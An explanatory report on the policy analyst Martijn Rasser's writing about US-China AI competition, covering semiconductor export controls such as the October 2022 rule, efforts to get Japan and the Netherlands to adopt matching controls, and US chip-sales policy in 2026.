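# Martijn Rasser on US-China AI competition and semiconductor export controls

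## Martijn Rasser's career and how chip export controls work

Martijn Rasser is a technology policy analyst and a former US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer. Since 2019 he has written about how the United States should compete with China in artificial intelligence (AI) and in semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on. Much of that work concerns export controls, which forbid companies from sending certain goods, software, knowledge or services abroad without a government licence.

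Rasser (2023) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress, that export controls give a government real leverage where China depends on one or a few foreign suppliers. He thinks such cases are rare. His main example is the equipment used to manufacture semiconductors. Even there, he says, the United States needs the other supplier countries to impose the same limits. For the longer run, he wants a standing technology alliance of "techno-democracies", his word for democracies with leading technology industries. He treats investment in American research, factories and skilled workers as part of the same strategy.

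Rasser worked on foreign emerging technologies and weapons research at the CIA, according to *Martijn Rasser*, an official biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He also served as a senior adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. After leaving government, he was chief of staff at Muddy Waters Capital, an investment research firm, and then director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI startup. In 2019 he joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he spent nearly four years and rose from senior fellow to director of the technology and national security programme. By April 2023 he was managing director of Datenna, a China-intelligence company with offices in the Netherlands and Virginia, and he still ran its US operations in March 2024. He later moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit policy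 group. *Martijn Rasser*, a speaker page from the think tank ITIF, lists him as SCSP's senior director for economy, while his social media profile listed him as senior adviser in late 2025.

Two of these employers have a stake in his subject. Datenna's *Welcoming our new Supervisory Board* (2024) describes a platform the company sells to governments that maps Chinese companies, research institutes, patents and state research funding. Officials need that kind of information to judge whether a Chinese buyer is a front for the military, so stricter enforcement of export controls would probably bring Datenna business. SCSP, by contrast, has a tie to Nvidia, the American designer of leading AI chips, which loses Chinese sales when Washington tightens the rules. In late 2025, Rasser (2025) announced on social media that SCSP and Nvidia were launching a joint task force on AI and the future of work.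 Neither tie shows that his views follow his employers' interests, and he told the commission in 2023 that he was speaking for himself.

### Who makes an advanced chip

Training an AI model means repeating simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, an enormous number of times. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images, performs many of these operations at once. Developers link many GPUs together to work on one model, so the speed of the links matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips. Analysts call the resulting processing power compute. A country without access to the best GPUs can still develop AI, but it has to use slower chips or more of them, which takes more time and electricity.

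The supply of such chips runs through several countries. A manufacturer coats a thin silicon wafer, projects a circuit pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. This can take two months and thousands of steps, according to a note from the American Society of International Law, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023). A factory, or fab, costs billions of dollars, and one machine inside it can cost more than a hundred million. Few companies can afford to compete, and many specialise in a single step.

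American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the most powerful AI chips and have them made in Taiwan, mainly by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The United States' share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent by 2022, when it made none of the most advanced chips.

The Taiwanese factories depend in turn on foreign machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research supply them from the United States, Tokyo Electron from Japan, and ASML and ASM International from the Netherlands. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) put the three countries' combined share of the equipment market at 90 percent and describe China as entirely dependent on foreign sources for the machines needed to make advanced chips. They call this a chokepoint,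 meaning a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut a buyer off. Kevin Wolf, Rasser's co-author, ran export administration at the US Department of Commerce from 2010 to 2017.

The United States can therefore apply pressure through both the most advanced GPUs and chipmaking equipment. It can restrict the GPUs more or less alone, because American firms design them and every factory that could make them uses some American equipment. It shares control of chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands.

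### From the control list to a chip from Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces most US export controls on commercial technology. Its Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical parameters, and each entry specifies which destinations require a licence. An exporter whose product and destination match an entry has to apply to BIS before shipping. Officials judge some applications case by case and review others under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it.

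BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutes that the government considers a security risk. A seller may need a licence to ship a listed company a product that an unlisted company can buy freely. Finally, end-use controls apply to any product that the exporter knows will serve a particular purpose.

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders Nvidia A100 GPUs at the end of October 2022. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them from there to China, so a control that covered only exports from the United States would not cover the sale. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a version of it for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the regulation that Washington announced on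 7 October 2022 and that this report calls the October 2022 rule.

The seller's lawyers would first check the chip's performance. The new list entry covers chips that can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The A100 meets both conditions.

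Then comes the chip's origin. It qualifies if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as a production machine, is itself the product of US technology or software. Since all chip factories use at least some American-made equipment, Rasser and Wolf conclude that every GPU of this class in the world now falls under US jurisdiction. The last condition concerns destination: the seller must know that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China. All of this holds for the order in question, so a shipment from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer needs a licence from Washington. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial, and the customer almost certainly gets nothing. (Nvidia and AMD had in fact received individual notices restricting such sales at the end of August; the October 2022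 rule turned the restriction into general law.)

The example also shows the limits of this kind of control. It covered only chips that met both performance conditions, so Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the A800. BIS closed that gap in 2023 by looking at total processing performance and performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The licence requirement applies to the chip itself, so it does not cover a Chinese firm that rents time on A100s in someone else's data centre and imports no chip. In his 2023 testimony, Rasser cited *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese firms were already training AI models on A100s through cloud services.

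In 2020, BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made with US tools for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. That control applied to a named customer, so it could be weakened if the customer reorganised. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, reportedly with some research teams and design capabilities. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. The 2022 version of the rule for advanced chips applies to China as a whole, so a buyer cannot avoid it by changing its name or owner.

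### The five parts of the October 2022 rule

BIS brought the rule into force in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. It cited China's military modernisation, including the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the use of AI to monitor Chinese citizens. It expected about 1,700 additional licence applications a year, nearly all of them for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Rasser and Wolf, who approved of the rule and its timing, divide it into five parts, one of which is the control on AI chips.

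A second part adds chipmaking equipment to the Commerce Control List. The new entry covers deposition machines, which lay thin films of material on a wafer. One item is equipment that can deposit a cobalt layer 10 nanometres thick or less on a metal connection. The entry mainly affects Applied Materials and Lam Research, which sell the machines. According to Rasser and Wolf, BIS restricted only American machines that had no foreign alternative at the time, but they thought Tokyo Electron and ASM International could produce substitutes within months.

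Another part deals with people and know-how. "US persons", a category that takes in American companies as well as citizens and green-card holders, may not help to develop or produce advanced chips at a factory in China without a licence. Help includes servicing a machine, and it includes arranging the delivery of foreign goods that US law would otherwise not reach. ASML and the Beijing equipment maker Naura took US persons off such work shortly after the announcement. The restriction depends on what the factory makes:

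| Type of chip | Function | The factory is covered if it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processes data | Chips with non-planar transistors, or chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below |
| NAND memory | Stores data when the power is off | Chips with 128 layers or more |
| DRAM memory | Holds the data a processor is using | Chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |

The same thresholds apply to goods. An exporter needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knows the item will be used to make chips at such a factory. If the exporter cannot find out what the factory makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, and related software and technology. BIS presumes it will deny licences for factories owned by Chinese companies, but it reviews applications case by case for factories whose parent company is from the US or certain partner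 countries. TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, which all have factories in China, received one-year licences.

Accounts of the logic threshold differ. A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon, while a non-planar one rises from the surface in a fin or a similar three-dimensional shape, which lets engineers pack transistors more tightly and control them better. The legal text covers chips that are either non-planar or made at 16/14 nanometres or below. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), combines the two criteria and describes non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. A plant making non-planar chips at 22 nanometres would therefore be covered under the legal text but not under the press release's description. Rasser and Wolf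 describe 16/14 nanometres as the most advanced planar generation. This looks like a slip, since manufacturers had generally moved to fins by then, but it does not affect their broader point that BIS wanted to hold Chinese factories at older technology.

The fourth part targets China's own equipment makers. It prohibits unlicensed exports of US goods, software or technology to China for developing or producing chipmaking equipment, including parts and components, whether the equipment would make old or new types of chips. Without this rule, a Chinese firm that couldn't buy finished American machines could have bought American components and built its own.

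The fifth part covers supercomputers, which BIS defines as systems that can perform at least 100 petaflops at double precision (100,000 trillion calculations per second on 64-bit numbers), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Suppliers need a licence for chips and other specified items that will go into such a machine in China, including foreign-made products of US technology. BIS also widened the range of foreign-made goods that require a licence when the buyer is one of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These include the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

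The October 2022 rule therefore covered chips made in factories all over the world. Its controls on chipmaking equipment, however, applied mostly to American companies and American staff, so Japanese and Dutch firms could still sell comparable machines and send their own engineers to maintain them. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in 2024. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls and would then require it to impose American controls on the equipment of those that had not, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

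## Deciding what to restrict and when

Rasser's December 2020 commentary for CNAS, *Rethinking Export Controls*, set out his rules for choosing what to restrict. He argued that Washington had designed its export controls for a time when American technology had few rivals, and that it kept using them as if nothing had changed. The US share of the world's research and development spending fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018. US spending stayed at around 3 percent of the country's economic output throughout, but other countries, above all China, greatly increased theirs. By 2020, a buyer turned away by an American firm could often find a comparable product elsewhere.

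Rasser lists six unintended consequences of export controls. American companies lose sales to paperwork and delay. Foreign manufacturers design American parts out of their products, and foreign competitors take over the customers. Joint research with allies gets harder. The target country works harder to replace foreign technology with its own, which is called indigenization. Finally, companies cannot plan because the rules are vague. The American chipmaker Micron complained that it was losing sales while it waited for licences to export to China. Several of its American competitors decided that the controls did not cover their products and kept shipping.

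His fullest example is the satellite industry. In 1998 new rules placed satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern exports of weapons and military technology. American firms had about 75 percent of the world market before the change and less than half by 2012. In a Commerce Department survey of nearly 1,000 organisations, 35 percent reported that they had lost space-related sales between 2009 and 2012 because of export controls. European firms would presumably have won some of this business anyway, and Rasser wrote only that the controls "likely" harmed the industry. Prices are better evidence, because manufacturers outside the United States advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which customers could buy without American permission, and often sold them for more than an American equivalent.

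In the other case, Congress's audit agency found in 2002 that US limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China were ineffective. European and Japanese companies had kept selling China machines less than two generations behind the best on the market.

Rasser drew three tenets from this record. "Work with allies" means imposing most controls together with the other countries that have the technology. "Raise the threshold" means restricting a technology only when the buyer has no other way to get it, and aiming controls at the target country's effort to develop its own technology instead of using them to win concessions. "Reframe the goal" means treating controls as one part of a national technology strategy that also pays for research. He was criticizing the first Trump administration, which he thought used export controls as a "haphazard and blunt tool".

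### The October 2022 rule and the 2020 tenets

The ban on advanced AI chips meets Rasser's conditions well. The foreign direct product rule covered every foreign-made equivalent, so Washington could act alone and still cut off China's legal supply. The ban also applied to all of China, which fits Rasser's 2020 warning that controls on one or a few named companies are difficult and costly to enforce.

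The controls on chipmaking equipment are a harder case. On the day the rule appeared, China had no other source for the restricted machines. But Japanese and Dutch substitutes were only months away, and Rasser and Wolf thought Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023 unless the two governments stepped in. This was the situation the auditors had described twenty years earlier. The aim, at least, matched the advice to raise the threshold. Previous administrations had tried to keep China a few generations behind in sensitive technology, whereas the Biden administration wanted to freeze China's most advanced factories where they were. (The third tenet is a test of a whole national strategy, and a single regulation can hardly pass or fail it.)

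Rasser's approval of the rule therefore fits his earlier writing on chips more easily than his earlier writing on equipment. In 2020 he wanted governments to draft controls together in most cases. Two years later he and Wolf, who had given him feedback on the 2020 commentary, approved of acting first and persuading the allies afterwards. They pointed out that talks with The Hague and Tokyo had gone on since Biden's inauguration without agreement, and that Washington had shown it had "skin in the game" by restricting American firms. They still called it imperative to bring the allies in, and concluded that acting at once was right "particularly if" that cooperation came soon. As Rasser knew well, acting first meant that American companies could lose sales, with little effect on China, for as long as the allies held out.

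### The case for acting at once

Some opponents of the chip ban thought it would waste leverage that was still growing. The compute used in the final training run of a machine learning model was doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would double six times between 2022 and 2027, so a training run would need 64 times as many of the same chips. These opponents reasoned that a ban imposed in 2027 would do far more damage, and that Chinese chipmakers would not have had five years to prepare for it.

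Rasser and Wolf doubted that anyone could count on this. Forecasting another country's technology is hard even when the two countries do research together, and China was hiding its progress while joint research dwindled. The cost of computing also gave researchers a strong reason to break the trend. They could try transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task and so needs less data for the next, or hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Chinese firms could also rent computing power abroad. Nvidia's recent release of the H100, a much better chip than the A100, was a more immediate reason to act in the autumn of 2022.

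This is a stronger argument against waiting than for the ban. If AI comes to need much less compute, a ban imposed in 2022 also loses force over time. Their position makes sense if leverage was likely to shrink and Washington had to use it while it lasted. Chips are also used to train models for years after they are sold, which helps their case.

The other objection was that the ban would push China to develop its own technology faster, until it had chips made without any American technology and therefore outside US jurisdiction. Rasser had made much the same point in 2020, when he wrote that Chinese leaders were using American restrictions as a guide to what to develop. He thought the effort could make China more competitive even if it fell short, because it would bring more research and more trained engineers. In 2022 he and Wolf accepted that Beijing would want self-reliance more than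 before, but thought this would not be enough to achieve it. China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015. Corruption had held back its chip industry, which also lacked components, skills and experienced people that more money alone would not supply. They were more worried that companies in allied countries would remove American content from their products, and called this a calculated risk.

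### How the forecasts turned out

When Rasser and Wolf wrote, companies were already redesigning chips to fall under the limits. Nvidia had announced the A800, and the Chinese firms Alibaba and Biren were reducing the speed of chips they had in development. Rasser and Wolf expected officials to examine whether such chips could still train leading models, and BIS tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The second Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

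The suggestion that AI might come to need less compute is harder to judge. Demand for chips is still strong. In September 2026 Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But companies may train and run more models when each one needs less compute, so strong demand does not rule out such savings.

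China has not become self-sufficient. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye multiply each company's chip output by the performance of each chip and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei also has trouble meeting demand within China.

But the controls have not stopped Chinese manufacturing from advancing either. Chinese companies have upgraded older ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026). That is well past the 16/14-nanometre limit that the October 2022 rule was meant to enforce. China owns several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot buy. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, another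 Washington think tank, estimates that these machines could print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Dies are the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, and Huawei still has to turn them into working products. Even so, Rasser and Wolf were too hopeful in expecting the administration to largely achieve its objectives.

They also warned that Beijing might try to corner the market in older chips by undercutting firms such as TSMC on price, leaving other countries dependent on Chinese supply. These chips, of the 28-nanometre generation, go into cars, consumer electronics and some weapons. Market shares alone could not show whether the controls had caused this, because China was building up its chip industry long before 2022 and its factories could already make older chips.

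Rasser and Wolf's clearest mistake was to underestimate China's willingness to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. They thought China was unlikely to do so because the step would be "highly escalatory". China did restrict mineral exports, and BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* describes this as leverage that pushed the United States to soften its position on chips. Rasser knew of the weakness, having written in 2020 that China had a near lock on mining and processing rare earths, and that each F-35 fighter aircraft needed 425 pounds (193 kilograms) of them.

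### How much the controls explain

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), another Epoch AI study, Cottier and Bye estimate its size from satellite images and public documents. They put its AI computing capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028, and attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls.

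Comparing one Chinese site with the world's largest overstates the gap between the two countries. Each country's total data centre capacity is a better starting point. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates it at 56 gigawatts for the United States and a little over 24 for China. If both countries filled their data centres with the same chips, the United States would have about 2.3 times as much compute. The research firm Rhodium Group expects it to have about seven times as much in 2027 if Washington loosens its controls, and more than that if it tightens them. Most of the difference beyond 2.3 times presumably comes from the chips, since China has plenty of electricity.

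This separates the causes only roughly. The capacity figures include data centres that do no AI work, and a company that cannot get good chips has less reason to build data centres. Nvidia was also ahead of Huawei before 2022. Still, Somala and Bye find that export controls constrain the most important ways Huawei could increase production, so the controls probably account for a good deal of the gap in compute.

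The gap between the models appears to be smaller. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race and point to GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone can download. This is a broad judgement, not a measurement. Better algorithms may be part of the explanation, and Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. The strength of a model is not evidence of how many customers its developer can serve or how many experiments the developer can run. So there is good evidence that the controls have limited the scale of Chinese AI, but much less that they have held back its best models. None of these figures measures the rule's effect on weapons or surveillance, which were the official reason for it.

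### US policy on chip sales to China in 2026

Washington has since abandoned part of the policy that Rasser and Wolf defended. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its users and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States. A 25 percent tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

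BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies asked to sell, according to records released by a House committee and described in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records mark them as approved and not shipped.

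Far fewer chips arrived, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Its rules required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

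Other parts of US policy have become stricter. A November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the end of that month, Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said controls would be "tightened up" if some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

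Critics of strict controls start from harms that Rasser himself described in 2020, based partly on work by Stephen Ezell and Caleb Foote at the think tank ITIF. He noted that Asian makers of high-performance computers had gained market share while export rules held back their American competitors. The same could happen with AI chips. Sales to China help pay for Nvidia's next designs, and a ban leaves Huawei with the whole Chinese market, including the programmers who would otherwise write software for Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only hasten Chinese self-reliance and that the United States should keep China dependent on American compute. According to a comment republished in WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), restricting hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced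 AI.

The events of 2026 are evidence against the hope of keeping China dependent on American suppliers. When Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing kept most of them out. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, so for now American sales would mostly add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei. Critics can reply that Beijing learned from years of American bans not to rely on American suppliers, and the evidence does not rule this out.

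Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, allows a rough test of the argument about self-reliance. It models how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting compute from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
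| Tighter controls, with strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are right that tighter controls are what turns slow growth into quick growth, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030, the same as with looser controls and slow growth. On these numbers, the controls would have neither helped nor backfired by 2030. The comparison leaves out the revenue American firms would lose, and it stops in 2030, when China's factories would still be expanding.

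## Getting allied governments to adopt the same controls

The United States could ban exports of advanced AI chips to China by itself, but controls on chipmaking equipment work best when Japan and the Netherlands restrict the same machines. Two years before the October 2022 export rule, Rasser had published a plan for bringing such governments together.

### The alliance proposed in 2020

Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020), in *Common Code*, proposed a standing technology alliance of ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rebecca Arcesati worked at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, and Shin Oya at the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo. The other authors, Ainikki Riikonen and Monika Bochert, worked with Rasser at CNAS. (Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, made a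 similar proposal that autumn in "Uniting the Techno-Democracies", an article in *Foreign Affairs*.)

The ten countries have large economies, broad technical abilities and a commitment to democracy and human rights. They would not sign a treaty. A small secretariat would organise meetings, temporary groups of experts would do most of the work, and national leaders would meet once a year. Each country would have one vote, and the group would act by consensus. The European Union would have a seat but no vote.

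Rasser wanted a small alliance, with no vote for the EU, so that it could make decisions quickly, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020), a record of the launch event. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, said at the event that "peeling off" individual EU countries could weaken the EU's position. She preferred a larger coalition because a small group might agree more easily but lack the scale to influence the rest of the world. Rasser answered that the plan was a starting point for discussion.

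Two items on the alliance's first agenda concern chips directly. The members would align their controls on chipmaking equipment, since the three main supplier countries would all belong. They would also form a consortium to build chip factories in several countries, at $10 billion to $20 billion each. The consortium was partly meant to compensate equipment makers, which would lose their Chinese customers under a ban but could sell machines to the new factories in member countries. Rasser and his co-authors thought that Washington had often asked allies to restrict technology without offering them enough in return.

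The plan drew on three workshops and a survey. Of the 52 people who answered a question about the need for a new group, 37 called the need urgent and none thought existing channels were enough. The survey is weak evidence of what governments would accept, because it went to 643 people and received only 66 responses, 40 of them from the United States and only two each from Japan and the Netherlands.

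### Why Rasser wants new institutions

In his April 2023 testimony, Rasser offered a longer list of possible members, adding Finland, India, Israel and Sweden but omitting the EU without explanation. The 2020 plan had treated all four added countries as outside partners. It favored India joining eventually, but informal talks with Indian officials and the country's tradition of nonalignment suggested that India would not want to be a founding member.

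Rasser also called for a new export control regime, an arrangement in which governments agree on what to restrict and enforce the restrictions under their own laws. Four such regimes already exist. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

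Rasser objects that governments did not design these regimes for a strategic competition over technology, and that the idea of dual-use goods is largely obsolete. A chip factory's machines, for example, can be entirely commercial and still matter to an army. Russia also belongs to three of the four regimes and can block their decisions, which require consensus. He wanted the new regime to cover strategic technology and to take over the work on weapons proliferation that Russia obstructs.

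Rasser's precedent was the controls that the United States and its partners imposed together on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They show that allies can coordinate outside the old export control regimes. But those governments largely agreed about the threat, and Russia was a far smaller market for chipmaking equipment than China. It is harder to decide what to do when a major supplier disagrees.

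The G7 is closer to the size Rasser has in mind, but it lacks some of the countries he wants to include. He and his co-authors thought that adding them and turning an economic forum into a technology body would confuse its purpose. The "Chip 4", a proposed group of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, has no European members, and Rasser doubted that it could make supply chains more resilient without them. He also worried that there were so many separate talks on chips that even the US government would struggle to manage them, and smaller governments have fewer officials to send.

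The gaps are easiest to see by membership:

| Group | Main equipment suppliers | South Korea | Taiwan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Yes | No | Yes |
| G7 | United States, Japan | No | No | No |
| Chip 4 | United States, Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rasser's alliance, 2020 and 2023 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Yes | No | No |

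Both of Rasser's lists omit Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, and neither text gives a reason. *Common Code* treats Taiwan as a partner that the alliance should help to screen investments, keep its engineers from being lured to China and build factories abroad. The reason for the omission may be diplomatic, since the plan includes an annual meeting of leaders and none of the ten proposed members formally recognises Taiwan as a state. Rasser's complaint that the Chip 4 leaves out essential countries also applies to his own alliance. Taiwan mainly buys chipmaking equipment, so its absence matters less for equipment controls than for a plan to spread chip factories across several countries.

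### The Dutch disagreement of 2022

The Netherlands already blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China when Washington asked it to go further, but it did not accept that controls should begin with equipment for 16/14-nanometre logic chips. Rasser and Wolf traced the disagreement partly to different views of the threat. Dutch officials were willing to stop a shipment meant for a military user. Washington's concern was that the machines would make chips for computers that engineers would use to design weapons. Most of the chips would end up in ordinary commercial products, so the danger seemed to Dutch officials too indirect to justify controls that only the Netherlands would impose.

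Japan was more sympathetic to the American view but had no incentive to move before the Dutch. If it had moved first, Tokyo Electron would have given up sales that ASM International could still make.

Money was the other obstacle. In October 2022 ASM International expected the US controls to cut its sales in China by 40 percent. China accounted for about 16 percent of its roughly $1.7 billion in revenue, so the expected loss was about 6 percent of revenue, or around $110 million a year. That loss, which didn't include the effect of any Dutch controls, would have hurt the company without threatening its survival.

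ASML had more to lose because it earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China, where its sales had doubled between 2019 and 2021, and because the US government might next ask the Dutch government to restrict the company's deep ultraviolet machines. Rasser and Wolf expected both companies to argue that they needed Chinese revenue to pay for research and stay ahead of American competitors.

They advised sharing more US intelligence with the Dutch and explaining more openly the link between commercial machines and weapons. They also suggested assuring ASM International and ASML that equipment orders from new American factories would more than replace their lost Chinese sales. This resembles the bargain in *Common Code*, with American factories in place of a joint consortium.

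### What a consensus rule could have done

An alliance would probably have helped more with Japan's hesitation than with the Dutch objection. Japan was waiting for another government to act, and a forum where both could commit on the same day would have removed much of the risk of acting first. The Netherlands disagreed with the proposal itself. According to *Common Code*, decisions to align members' regulations would most likely need unanimity, so a Dutch refusal would have blocked a joint control and left Japan with the same reason to wait. Washington could still have acted alone under the plan.

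The authors' survey gave some warning of this. Of 48 people who answered a question about how the alliance should decide, 20 preferred some form of majority vote, 15 preferred consensus with a right to abstain, and one chose unanimity. One respondent wrote that a binding restriction on technology was "probably never going to be agreed by consensus" and suggested binding only the countries that voted in favour.

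Letting members abstain could work for a research project, which a few of them can start without the rest. It would not work for chipmaking equipment if a main supplier abstained, because that country's companies could sell China what the others withheld. The problem with majority voting is that an alliance without a treaty cannot legally make an outvoted government change its export rules.

Rasser and his co-authors still preferred consensus, because they thought that without it governments would go back to arguing over decisions case by case. The alliance would have to persuade or compensate a reluctant supplier, much as American diplomats were already trying to do, but its members would be in regular contact before a dispute and more countries would share the cost. For equipment controls alone, an agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would cover most of the market.

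### The controls of 2023

The three governments reached such an agreement in early 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which project the circuit pattern through water to print finer lines. The allies had largely followed, as Rasser and Wolf had bet they would, though it took nearly a year from the American rule.

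Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. Not all of this was stockpiling, since ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders after customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. But many of these machines would have been harder or impossible to buy if the three governments had acted together in October 2022.

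Waiting for the allies would also have had a drawback, because American companies could have kept selling advanced equipment to China during those months. The comparison therefore favours early agreement over acting alone, but it does not show that the United States should have delayed its own controls once the talks had stalled.

Rasser was more guarded in April 2023 than he had been four months earlier, when he approved of the rule. He thought the Biden administration might well get the allied support it wanted in this case, but that seeking it after issuing the rule was "not a sustainable way of operating". He wanted Washington to build on the joint controls against Russia instead.

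The agreement also left Dutch and Japanese engineers free to maintain machines in China's advanced factories, which the October 2022 rule had stopped Americans from doing. Rasser and Wolf noted that the allies were apparently not even discussing limits on their own citizens' services. Allied governments have "catch-all" powers to stop citizens from helping a foreign weapons programme. The United States had used its version to cover advanced chipmaking in general, on the grounds that Chinese policy requires commercial technology to serve the military. Rasser and Wolf thought that getting other countries to read their laws this way was probably "a bridge too far", but they believed the controls' long-term effect depended on the allies restricting these services too.

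### The MATCH Act

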